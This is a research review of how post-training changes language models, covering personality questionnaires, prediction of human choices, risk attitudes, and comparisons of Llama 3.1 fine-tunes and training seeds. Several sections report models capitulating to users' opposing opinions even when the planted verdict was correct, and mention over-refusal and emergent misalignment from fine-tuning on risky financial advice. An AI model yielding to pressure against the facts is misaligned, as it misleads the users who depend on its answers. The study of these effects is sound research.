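Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that fine-tuning writes new patterns into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than putting a detachable filter over a neutral core. On this view, there was no unbiased R1 beneath the censorship for Perplexity to uncover, and it could only train in different answers, whose slant would depend on who or what wrote them.

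A search found no independent test of R1 1776's general political leaning. Researchers could test this by asking both R1 and R1 1776 identically worded questions about China, the United States and several other governments, in Chinese and English. If R1 1776 were harsher than R1 only towards China, the change might have corrected R1's bias or introduced a new one, and human experts would have to check the answers against the historical record to tell which.

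## Personality tests before and after post-training

Perplexity changed one part of a finished model. Comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it instead measures the combined effect of all the post-training. Researchers often make this comparison with personality questionnaires written for people.

Most of these comparisons use the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low moods). The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and people rate each from 1 to 5. A trait's score is the average rating of its statements, after reversing the ratings for statements that describe the opposite of the trait.

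An assistant will answer a survey question with a number if told to, but a base model may write more survey questions instead. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) therefore ends the base models' prompt with the words "My rating is", so that a number is the natural continuation. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers and takes the most likely one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) scores base models in the same way on 8,000 multiple-choice questions. This method always produces a score, even if the model would almost never have written any of the answers.

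### How the scores change

Han and colleagues tested six pairs of base models and assistants from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They added a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour to reach a goal. Each model rated every statement 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three levels of randomness.

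The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts from the six trait scores whether a set of answers came from an assistant or a base:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{assistant})}{P(\text{base})} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for trait $k$ in standard deviations. The coefficient was 1.48 for openness, 0.74 for agreeableness and −1.20 for neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly. Han and colleagues conclude that assistants are about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness and one standard deviation lower in neuroticism.

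The directions of the differences are better supported than their sizes, because these coefficients are not gaps between averages. A value of 1.48 means that one more standard deviation of openness, with the other traits held fixed, multiplies the odds that the answers came from an assistant by $e^{1.48}$, or about 4.4. If openness were the only predictor and were normally distributed with the same spread in two equally sized groups, that coefficient would correspond to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. With six related traits, the true gap could be larger or smaller. The agreeableness result is also borderline, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.44.

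The assistants' scores varied less than the base models' under repeated prompting for every trait except agreeableness. Han and colleagues report a reduction for the Big Five of 40% in one place and 60% or more in another. The correlations between the assistants' traits were also more like those found in people. For example, self-regulation fell as neuroticism rose in the assistants but not in the base models. Post-training may have given these models a more stable personality or only taught them to answer questionnaires.

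### Whether both models take the same test

Comparing two groups' scores requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI with questionnaires made for people, explains it as a test measuring the same thing in each group. In symbols, for an answer $X_i$ to statement $i$, a trait level $\xi$ and a group $g$:

$$P(X_i \mid \xi, g) = P(X_i \mid \xi)$$

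For test scores to be comparable, respondents with the same level of a trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If this fails for a base model and the assistant trained from it, their scores can differ even when they have the same level of the trait.

Suppose a test measures a trait with ten statements, each answered on a scale of 1 to 5, and agreeing raises the score on eight of them and lowers it on two. A model that answers 2 to everything scores (8 × 2 + 2 × 4)/10, or 2.4, and one that answers 4 to everything scores 3.6. Neither model's answers depend on what the statements say, yet the 1.2-point gap looks like a large difference in personality. Post-training could produce such a gap just by making a model more likely to agree.

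Serapio-García and colleagues found strong evidence that base models don't take personality tests in the same sense as assistants. They gave each model two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 statements, using 1,250 prompts that covered every combination of 50 short biographies, five instructions and five ways of presenting the answers. If both questionnaires measure extraversion, a model's two extraversion scores should rise and fall together across the prompts. The table shows the correlation between the two questionnaires, averaged over the five traits.

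| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

For the base models, a trait's score on one questionnaire did not predict its score on the other, so it is doubtful that they had a level of openness for post-training to raise. The test somewhat favours assistants, though, because the model was prompted to answer as the person in the biography, and assistants learn to follow such instructions.

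The order of the answers can also distort a score. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and shuffled the options. Both base models and assistants favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". When the results were averaged over the orders, the base models chose almost evenly among the options. On a five-point personality scale, even choices would give a score of 3 for every trait, so an assistant's score could move away from 3 simply because the assistant had started to respond to the statements. However, base models might respond less randomly to other questions, because census questions about sex or health insurance have no sensible answer for a model.

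Shuffling the answers exposes this kind of bias, and using several wordings keeps the result from depending on one phrase. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the wording extensively. *The Personality Illusion* varied only the short system prompt and always ordered its rating scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The scoring rule can also change the result, and a later section describes persona probes whose ranking of models reverses when the rule changes. None of these checks shows that a score means anything outside the questionnaire, because showing that requires a test of behaviour.

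### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Han and colleagues ran such tests on 12 assistants, the six small ones and six larger models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a card game, each model was told that a bad card would lose points and end the game, then chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. To measure stereotyping, the researchers had each model assign words such as "peace" and "hostile" to "Black" or "White". Each model also answered factual questions and rated its confidence in the answers, then rated the same answers again, which gave separate measures of overconfidence and consistency. It also judged moral dilemmas twice, the second time after reading a user's opposing opinion.

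Research on people predicts the direction of most links between these behaviours and the traits. For example, extraverted people take more risks. Among the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, about what chance would give. When the non-significant links were included, only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, matching the human direction 82% of the time. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores (a coefficient of 3.95) but hardly affected their sycophancy (0.03).

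The share of significant links is still well above the roughly 5% expected by chance, so scores and behaviour may be connected in these models, but in ways that don't match the human pattern. However, the design only relates scores to behaviour within each model, across changes of system prompt and randomness, and an assistant's scores barely vary under such changes. It can't show whether a model that scores higher than another also behaves differently.

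Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of themselves with people's ratings of their behavior. Each model answered 300 questions 30 times about assistants' own habits, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. People's ratings were informative, since they correlated at 0.51 with those of AI judges. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. The correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings was highest for wordiness, at 0.40.

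Questions about a specific behaviour can predict it better than Big Five scores do. Even in people, Big Five scores rarely correlate above 0.20 with a particular behaviour, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion*. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes for each task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average in three of the four tasks, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy, so in the same conversation the models may have been staying consistent with what they had just written.

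All these behavioural tests used only assistants, so they can't show whether behaviour changed along with the rise in agreeableness scores. The Olmo 3 results are a reason for caution, because on the moral accounts one assistant yielded less than the shared base and the other yielded more, which a general increase in agreeableness would not predict.

### Predicting what people do

Base models can instead be tested on how well they predict human choices, which doesn't require them to describe themselves. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions and every earlier answer. In one experiment, people press one key if a string of letters,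 such as "seaplane", is a real word and another if it isn't.

The model reads the transcript up to each response $y_i$, and the researchers record the probability it gives to what the person actually did. Their measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid \text{transcript before } y_i)$$

A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means a better prediction, which Binz and colleagues treat as more human-like. To compare a base model with its post-trained version, they take the difference between their NLLs in each experiment, divide it by the spread of the values, and average the results. This is Cohen's $d$, for which 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

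Post-trained models predicted people less accurately than their base models in almost every comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The effects were small, averaging 0.11 for instruction training, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training to handle images. The gap was largest in tasks about language and reasoning. It also widened over four generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Alibaba changed both its base models and its post-training recipes over that period, so the trend can't be attributed to either change alone.

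A possible explanation is that post-training makes models overconfident. If a person picks the left option 70% of the time, a model that gives "left" a probability of 0.70 has an average NLL of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.95 has an average NLL of 0.93. Both models would predict "left" every time, so they would be equally accurate. If overconfidence were the whole problem, post-training would leave accuracy unchanged, but Binz and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy too.

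Using the assistants' own chat templates made the predictions worse, so the main results use plain text. But continuing a plain-text transcript is still much closer to what a base model learned to do. Some of the loss in prediction accuracy may therefore come from the assistants being worse at continuing transcripts, not from their own choices being less human.

Post-training doesn't have to reduce human-likeness. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the same data, predicted people's behavior better on tasks it had not been trained on, with an effect of 0.28. The loss in ordinary assistants therefore depends on what their developers train them to do.

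Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that the loss also depends on the task. They compared 120 pairs of base and assistant models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining. The base predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, and still led by about five to one when both models got the same format, whether plain text or the chat template. But the assistants won about four to one on single-round games and two to one on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do, which helps when people behave that way and hurts when they retaliate or return favours.

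This partly conflicts with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choices. Different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Shapira and colleagues used correlations, which don't penalise a model for overconfidence as long as its predictions rise and fall with people's choices.

### Attitudes to risk

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave models a questionnaire and also had them choose between two lotteries at a time. The questionnaire has 13 questions about money, such as whether to take $1,000 in cash or a 5% chance of $100,000, and a higher total means more willingness to take risks. They asked the questions in a neutral, an aggressive and a cautious tone, with five wordings of each.

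| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious | Lottery choices predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 82.7 |

In the neutral tone, both assistants were a little more cautious than their bases, but all four models fell into the questionnaire's "average" category. The tone of the prompt affected scores far more after post-training. The gap between Llama's scores with the cautious and aggressive prompts grew from about 10 points to about 27. A tester who used only one tone could have found almost any effect of post-training on risk-taking, depending on which tone they chose.

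The last column shows how well a formula predicts a model's choices. Wang and colleagues assumed that each sum of money $x$ has a value $u(x)$ for the model, and that a lottery's value $U$ is the average of these weighted by their probabilities. The chance of choosing the riskier lottery $R$ over the safer one $S$ is then

$$P(R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(R) - U(S))}}$$

They fitted many shapes of $u$, kept the best for each model and tested it on new choices. The formula predicted both assistants better than their bases, which suggests that the assistants' choices were more orderly. But $\beta$ measures how reliably the choices follow the values, and a low $\beta$ makes any model hard to predict. Llama's rise from 69.6% to 93.9% could therefore mean that post-training made its answers less erratic without changing its attitude to risk.

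Wang and colleagues also report that models aligned with human feedback fit the formula poorly. They base this on two models, a mathematics model (73.7%) and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (60.1%), so the result is weak evidence about preference training. The distilled model's low figure may not reflect its preferences, since the researchers found that reasoning models often got stuck reasoning and never gave a final answer.

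## Four public fine-tunes of Llama 3.1

The personality tests paired each base with one assistant. Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter base that Meta published in July 2024, has at least four assistants. Meta made Instruct, the Allen Institute made Tülu 3, the start-up Nous Research made Hermes 3, and DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Distill).

### What the developers set out to make

Meta's Instruct is a general assistant. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) cites its recipe as an example of a trend towards several rounds of training, a mixture of human and synthetic data, and more than one training method. Meta used DPO for preference training. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, Meta had also tried PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, but found that it needed more computing power and performed worse.

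The Allen Institute wanted Tülu 3 to be a recipe that anyone could repeat, so it released the data, the code and a checkpoint from every stage. In November 2024, none of the top 50 models on the Arena website had published its post-training data. Tülu 3 starts with SFT on public datasets and new synthetic examples. The DPO stage then compares the SFT model's answers with those of other models. The final RL stage uses rule-based rewards on mathematics problems and explicit instructions. Lambert and colleagues list their target skills as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety. They don't list a particular personality as a goal, though chat and safety data are bound to shape one.

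In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) say that Nous Research designed its training data to encourage the model to follow prompts "exactly" and neutrally, unlike commercial models that may refuse on moral grounds. They think that restrictions belong in the system built around a model, and they write that for Hermes there is "no such thing as latent thoughtcrime", so they removed refusals from the data. About 61% of its 390 million tokens are general instructions, and 6% are role-play. Hermes 3 is very sensitive to the system prompt. Without one, the largest version doesn't necessarily behave like a helpful assistant, so a test with an empty system prompt may not capture how Hermes 3 behaves in use.

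DeepSeek made R1-Distill by distillation, training the Llama base on text that R1 had written. DeepSeek wanted to give a small model R1's way of reasoning. The training probably also passed on the hesitant first-person voice that DeepSeek had chosen for R1.

Some of these intentions are visible in the scores that Lambert and colleagues published for the largest versions (405 billion parameters). The safety score is an average of six tests, and the other two columns show scores on the chat and instruction-following tests that DeepSeek also used.

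| 405B model | Safety | AlpacaEval 2 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct | 86.8 | 38.5 | 88.4 |
| Hermes 3 | 65.8 | 30.2 | 81.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 87.7 | 30.4 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 85.5 | 49.8 | 85.0 |
| Tülu 3, final | 86.7 | 51.4 | 86.0 |

Hermes 3's safety score is about 21 points below those of the other two finished models, as one would expect after its makers deleted the refusals. Tülu 3's safety score deserves some caution because the Allen Institute used the same tests during development and held back no unseen safety test. Within Tülu 3, DPO raised the chat score by 19 points, while the RL stage changed all three scores by less than 2. DeepSeek's R1 showed a similar split, with its chat scores rising sharply in the stage that included preference rewards.

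Hermes 3 was meant to follow prompts "exactly", but in Nous Research's own tests the 8B version scored 62.3% on IF-Eval, against 80.2% for Meta's Instruct. A model can be willing to do whatever the user asks and still fail to meet precise requirements, such as a set number of sentences.

The recipes also change with size. Teknium and colleagues applied DPO to the 8B version of Hermes 3, but found that it added almost nothing to the larger versions and released those after SFT alone. DeepSeek's 70B distilled model starts from a Llama assistant instead of a base model. A difference between the small and large versions of Hermes 3 or R1-Distill may therefore come from the recipe as well as the size.

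### Hedging in conversations between two models

Zhang and colleagues had the fine-tunes talk to each other. Each exchange began with a post from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents write the posts. One model replied to the post, and a second model replied after reading both. The researchers used Meta's Instruct, R1-Distill and two stages of Tülu 3 (after DPO and after RL), but not Hermes 3. Every model took each role with every partner, including a copy of itself, for 16 pairings. With 100,000 posts per pairing, they collected 1.6 million exchanges.

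They counted a second reply as hedged if its last paragraph contained at least one of the 18 hedging expressions. The table shows the percentage of second replies that were hedged. Columns show the model that wrote the second reply, and rows show the partner it replied to.

| First reply by | Meta's Instruct | Tülu 3, DPO | Tülu 3, RL | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
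| Tülu 3, DPO | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu 3, RL | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| R1-Distill | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

Meta's Instruct hedged most with every partner. The two Tülu columns differ by at most 2 points, so RL on checkable answers hardly affected hedging. That is plausible, since rewarding correct sums does not directly reward using "perhaps" more or less often.

R1-Distill hedged in 34% of its replies to itself and only 16% of its replies to Tülu 3. This gap, 18.22 points before rounding, is the study's main result. It measures how much one model's behaviour depends on its partner, not how much two siblings differ. The interaction between responder and partner can be calculated from the table in the same way as the interaction between base and recipe earlier. R1-Distill's column averages 21.5%, its row averages 29.0%, and the whole table averages 26.4%. If the effects of responder and partner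 were additive, R1-Distill would hedge in 21.5 + 29.0 − 26.4, or about 24%, of its replies to itself, so the interaction accounts for the other 10 points.

A first reply by R1-Distill is full of hedges, and a second copy may continue in that style. The other three models didn't adopt it. Meta's Instruct hedged as often after R1-Distill as after itself, and Tülu 3 hedged about as often after R1-Distill as after another Tülu model.

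Zhang and colleagues conclude that the recipe shapes conversation more than the model family does, since no pair of ordinary assistants from four different families showed a hedging gap as large as 18 points. But that comparison group contained no reasoning model. Without R1-Distill, the largest partner effect among the Llama models is 8 points, for Tülu 3's RL version, compared with a largest gap between families of 7.5 points. So the conclusion depends on one unusual model, and the researchers themselves say that reasoning distillation contributes most of the effect.

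The partner effect persisted when the researchers changed the system prompt to tell every model to act as a "thoughtful skeptic". R1-Distill's hedging rate still varied by 14.79 points depending on its partner. The effect did not appear in a model with a different base. DeepSeek had also distilled R1 into a Qwen model, which hedged in 19% to 20% of its replies with either partner. Reasoning models also don't all differ from other models in the same direction, since OpenAI's o3-mini hedged 6 to 7 points less than GPT-4o.

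### How far to trust the count

A list of expressions is a crude detector. "I think" may soften a claim, or it may be a verbal habit. To check the detector, Zhang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model label a sample of replies and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the two methods agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. On the Llama siblings, kappa was 0.38, which is usually called fair. For example, if both methods marked 30% of replies as hedged, they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.38 would mean they agreed on about 74%. Kappa was 0.70 for the assistants from different families but only 0.14 for the Qwen models, so detector error may explain the failure to find the partner effect there. No humans labeled the replies, so we don't know whether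 the list or the Qwen judge was more accurate.

The main comparison is partly protected from this problem because it uses the same responder and the same posts with different partners, so an error that affects all of the responder's replies equally cancels out. Comparisons between columns lack that protection. If R1-Distill learned to write "maybe" as part of its reasoning voice, the detector will misjudge its replies differently from Tülu 3's. The researchers repeated the analysis without the ten expressions whose frequency varied most between families, and the recipe effects remained larger than the family effects. But they chose those ten by family, so the check doesn't directly address expressions whose frequency varies between recipes on one base.

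The choice of passage matters even more. R1-Distill hedged in 93.3% of replies when the whole reply was counted, compared with 29% to 40% for the other three models. When only the last paragraph was counted, R1-Distill hedged in 22.2%, slightly less often than Tülu 3. In first replies to a post, the widest gap between recipes was 76.5 points over whole replies and 19.5 points over final paragraphs. The study gives 23.4 points as the widest gap between families in first replies, so recipes no longer clearly matter more than families when only final paragraphs are counted.

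Paragraph length affects the ranking too. R1-Distill's last paragraphs were about a fifth shorter than the others', so they had less room for hedges. They contained 0.81 hedges per thousand characters, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for Tülu 3 and 1.04 for Meta's Instruct.

Zhang and colleagues interpret R1-Distill as hedging while it reasons but not in its conclusions. However, they limited replies to 300 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it reaches a conclusion. Some of the replies' final paragraphs may therefore be reasoning that the limit cut short.

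The study also makes a wider set of comparisons across 11 models. One contrasts the recipes of DeepSeek-LLM-Chat and R1-Distill. Both carry DeepSeek's name, but DeepSeek-LLM-Chat was built on DeepSeek's own base and R1-Distill on Meta's, so only the Llama experiment isolates the recipe.

### How much the siblings yield

Huang and Cai ran the same pressure tests on Olmo 3 and on fine-tunes of Llama 3.1, including Hermes 3, which was not in the conversations. The table shows how much each model gave in, on average, to an opposing opinion on the factual claims, with plain role labels and with its own chat template.

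| Model | 8B, labels | 8B, template | 70B, labels | 70B, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Hermes 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Meta's Instruct | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

At 8B, all three assistants capitulated more than their base. At 70B, they capitulated less, except for Hermes 3 with its chat template. Meta's Instruct capitulated more than Tülu 3 at 8B but less at 70B, so which of the two is firmer depends on model size.

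Among the assistants, Hermes 3 deferred to the user most in three of the four columns, which fits its makers' wish for a model that does as it is told. A finer measurement at 70B, with plain labels, fits too. Tülu 3 followed the user's stated side more when the planted verdict was incorrect (a deference score of 0.14) than when it was correct (0.06), as one would want. Hermes 3 did the reverse (0.13 and 0.20), and Meta's Instruct scored about the same in both cases. This evidence is suggestive at most, since Hermes 3 differs from the others in far more than its makers' attitude to obedience.

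### Which questions the siblings yield on

The peanut-cookie story shows how much two fine-tunes of the same base can differ on a single question. Hermes 3 8B abandoned the planted verdict with a probability of 0.12 after a neutral remark and 0.94 after an opposing opinion. For Meta's Instruct, the probabilities were 0.49 and 0.60. Compared with the neutral remark, the opposing opinion raised the log-odds of abandoning the verdict by 4.7 for Hermes 3 and by 0.4 for Instruct, whose probability could have risen much further.

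These probabilities average over both planted verdicts, which makes Instruct's 0.49 ambiguous. A model that always called the act wrong would always abandon a planted "acceptable" and never abandon a planted "wrong", averaging 0.5. So would a model that answered at random. In the first case, Instruct was holding to a sensible view of its own and largely ignoring both the planted verdict and the user. Hermes 3's figures are clearer. It usually repeated the planted verdict until the user offered an opinion, then adopted that opinion.

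Huang and Cai picked this story, like the headbutting one, for its extreme gap. It has the largest difference among stories in the top third of one sibling's effects and the bottom third of the other's. The item maps for all 240 stories give a fairer picture. This table shows how much of the remaining error in predicting Tülu 3's map each source removes, for opposing opinions and with plain labels.

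| Source of the prediction | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Own SFT checkpoint | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Own DPO checkpoint | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Best sibling | 0.19 | 0.44 |

At 8B, Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint removes 85% of the error, while the best sibling, Meta's Instruct, removes 19%. The base's map doesn't improve the prediction at either size (a negative value means that adding it made the prediction slightly worse). The siblings resemble each other more at 70B, where Hermes 3 removes 44%, but the resemblance is weaker on the factual claims. There, with all 13 lines of pressure pooled, the best sibling removes only 2% at 8B and 13% at 70B, while Tülu 3's own DPO checkpoint removes 76% and 97%.

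Adding a readout of the base model's internal activity to the 8B prediction, as was done for Olmo 3, removed another 18% of the error. Apart from the most extreme one, readouts from unrelated models removed up to about 9%, so only part of the 18% can be specific to the Llama family.

A safety tester has to decide which questions to check first. Huang and Cai took the 48 stories, a fifth of the total, on which pressure most increased Tülu 3 70B's flips in sampled replies, and checked how many of them each source would have picked out. The DPO checkpoint's list contained about 43 of them (a precision of 0.90), a sibling's list contained 24 (0.50), and a random list would contain about 10. A list of the stories on which the final model flipped most without pressure contained none of them, partly because a model that already flips on a story has little room to flip more.

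A sibling is therefore better than nothing, but it misses half of the weak points. The DPO checkpoint does much better because only the RL stage separates it from the finished model. Anyone testing Meta's Instruct can't use this shortcut, because Meta has not released the intermediate checkpoints.

### Answering as someone else

Researchers often ask a model to answer a survey as a particular kind of person would. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether post-training makes models better at this. It uses American opinion surveys and compares groups defined by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering, and whether people live in a metropolitan area.

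They split the human respondents in half and used one half to find pairs of groups whose answers differed by at least 5 percentage points and by more than sampling error would explain. This gave 141 differences across 58 questions. In the other half, 95% of these differences went in the same direction. A model earned credit for each difference whose direction it got right, so guessing would score 50%.

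| Model | Directions right (%) | Change from base | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 53.5 | | |
| Meta's Instruct | 69.5 | +16.0 | 3.9 to 30.1 |
| Tülu 3 | 61.0 | +7.4 | −1.1 to 17.1 |

Meta's post-training clearly improved on the base. The change for Tülu 3 could be zero or as large as Instruct's. Instruct got 98 of the 141 directions right and Tülu 3 got 86, but no difference between any two finished models in the study survived correction for the number of comparisons. The results therefore don't establish that Meta's recipe improves this skill while the Allen Institute's doesn't. Both models remain far below the 95% that the second half of the respondents achieved.

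A model can get the direction of a difference right and still be far off on the percentages. On questions comparing age groups and sexes, both assistants predicted the distribution of human answers worse than the base did, with an extra loss of 0.215 for Instruct and 0.145 for Tülu 3, in the same logarithmic units as the NLL in Psych-201. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled each model's log-odds by a single number fitted to human data, the disadvantage disappeared. This suggests the assistants were mainly overconfident, an explanation Binz and colleagues also considered for their results. Rescaling can't reverse the direction of a group difference, so it doesn't change the scores in the table.

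The study also measured how strongly a persona affects a model's choices. The researchers wrote 287 one-line statements covering 57 attributes, such as age, religion and tolerance for risk, and had the models choose between options A and B. The effect of an attribute is the change in the log-odds of A when one statement about it replaces another. If $x$ is this effect in the base and $y$ the effect after training, the simplest rule is

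$$\hat{y} = g\,x$$

with one multiplier $g$ for every attribute. For Tülu 3, this rule described DPO much better than SFT. After the best single multiplier, 64% of the squared error of assuming no change remained for SFT, but only 22% for DPO. In other words, SFT altered which attributes mattered, while DPO mostly changed the strength of them all by a similar factor. DPO had a different effect on yielding, where it changed a good deal of Tülu 3's item map, so even one stage of one recipe can rearrange one behaviour and mostly rescale another.

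Zhou and colleagues also fitted a separate multiplier for each attribute within each kind of task and tested whether one sibling's multipliers worked on the other. Multipliers fitted on Tülu 3 did not predict Instruct's responses to new questions significantly better than a single multiplier fitted on Instruct itself, and Instruct's multipliers did no better on Tülu 3. Both sets did predict better than multipliers shuffled among the attributes, so the two recipes had something in common. But Tülu 3's multipliers had little chance of helping with Instruct, because even Instruct's own separate multipliers improved the prediction by only 0.07 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, with an interval from −3.46 to 1.97. For Tülu 3 the improvement was 2.11 points, with an interval that just included zero.

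In another test, the prompt gave a person's country, the United States or India, and a preference about risk, planning or social life. In the base model, the country affected choices 1.18 times as much when the preference was relevant to the question as when it was unrelated. In Tülu 3 the ratio fell to 0.76, so the country now mattered less when the preference was relevant. The ratio fell less in Instruct, and that change could be due to chance. The intervals for Tülu 3 and Instruct overlap, so this test doesn't clearly distinguish their training recipes either.

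## Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed

Researchers have only one version of each of the four Llama fine-tunes. If the Allen Institute trained Tülu 3 again on the same base and data with a new random seed, it would get a slightly different model, which might hedge less often or give in on different questions. A difference between Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 is therefore evidence about their recipes only if it is larger than the difference expected between two such versions of Tülu 3.

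### What the seed changes

In SFT and DPO, the seed sets the order of the training examples. Each batch changes the weights a little, and the effect of the next batch depends on those weights, so a different order leads to a different model.

Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Some of these matrices start with random values, which the seed also sets.

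In RL, chance also affects which answers the model writes during training, and the model then learns from those answers. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) describes a run with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, in which the seed controlled both the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers. A habit that happens to appear in a few correct answers early on can become more common and be rewarded again. SFT doesn't have this feedback loop because its examples are fixed in advance.

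Even two runs with the same seed can differ. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Researchers can force a fixed order, but many don't, so repeating a run on another system may give different weights.

### Three sources of spread

Suppose a test has $m$ questions and the model answers each one $k$ times. If researchers repeated the whole experiment with a new training run and new questions, the variance of the score would be roughly

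$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{mk} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{m}$$

The first term, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, comes from the training seed. The second comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question, and the third from which questions the test happens to include. Adding questions reduces the last two terms, while sampling more answers per question reduces only the second. Researchers can average out $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ only by training more models. When two models take the same test, some of the third term cancels out of the difference between their scores.

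Papers that report results "over three seeds" may not have trained a model three times. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) tests whether a model gives in when a panel of other models backs a wrong answer. The researchers used new seeds to redraw the wrong answers for 400 questions. The model gave in 75.75%, 78.00% and 79.50% of the time, a spread that comes from the test material. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), the researchers sent GPT-5.2 the same requests five times because OpenAI offers no seed setting. This measures how much the sampled answers of a single finished model vary.

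Sampling too few answers can also make training runs look more different than they are. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice several times, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. They looked for pairs in which one run had learned the advice at least as well as the other but behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest gap in behavior kept shrinking as they sampled more answers, so much of it had been sampling noise.

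### Cognitive biases over three seeds

Itzhak and colleagues measured how much the training seed changes a model's cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logical choice. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much it would allocate to some purpose. In a second version of the prompt, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

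One study trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B with LoRA, each on the instruction data its developers had used, and repeated the training with three seeds. For T5, it cut the data from 15 million examples to 350,000. It calculated the standard deviation across seeds for each of 32 biases and averaged the results. Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test. But bias scores have a range of 2 and MMLU accuracy has a range of 1, so the difference doesn't show that biases are less stable than knowledge.

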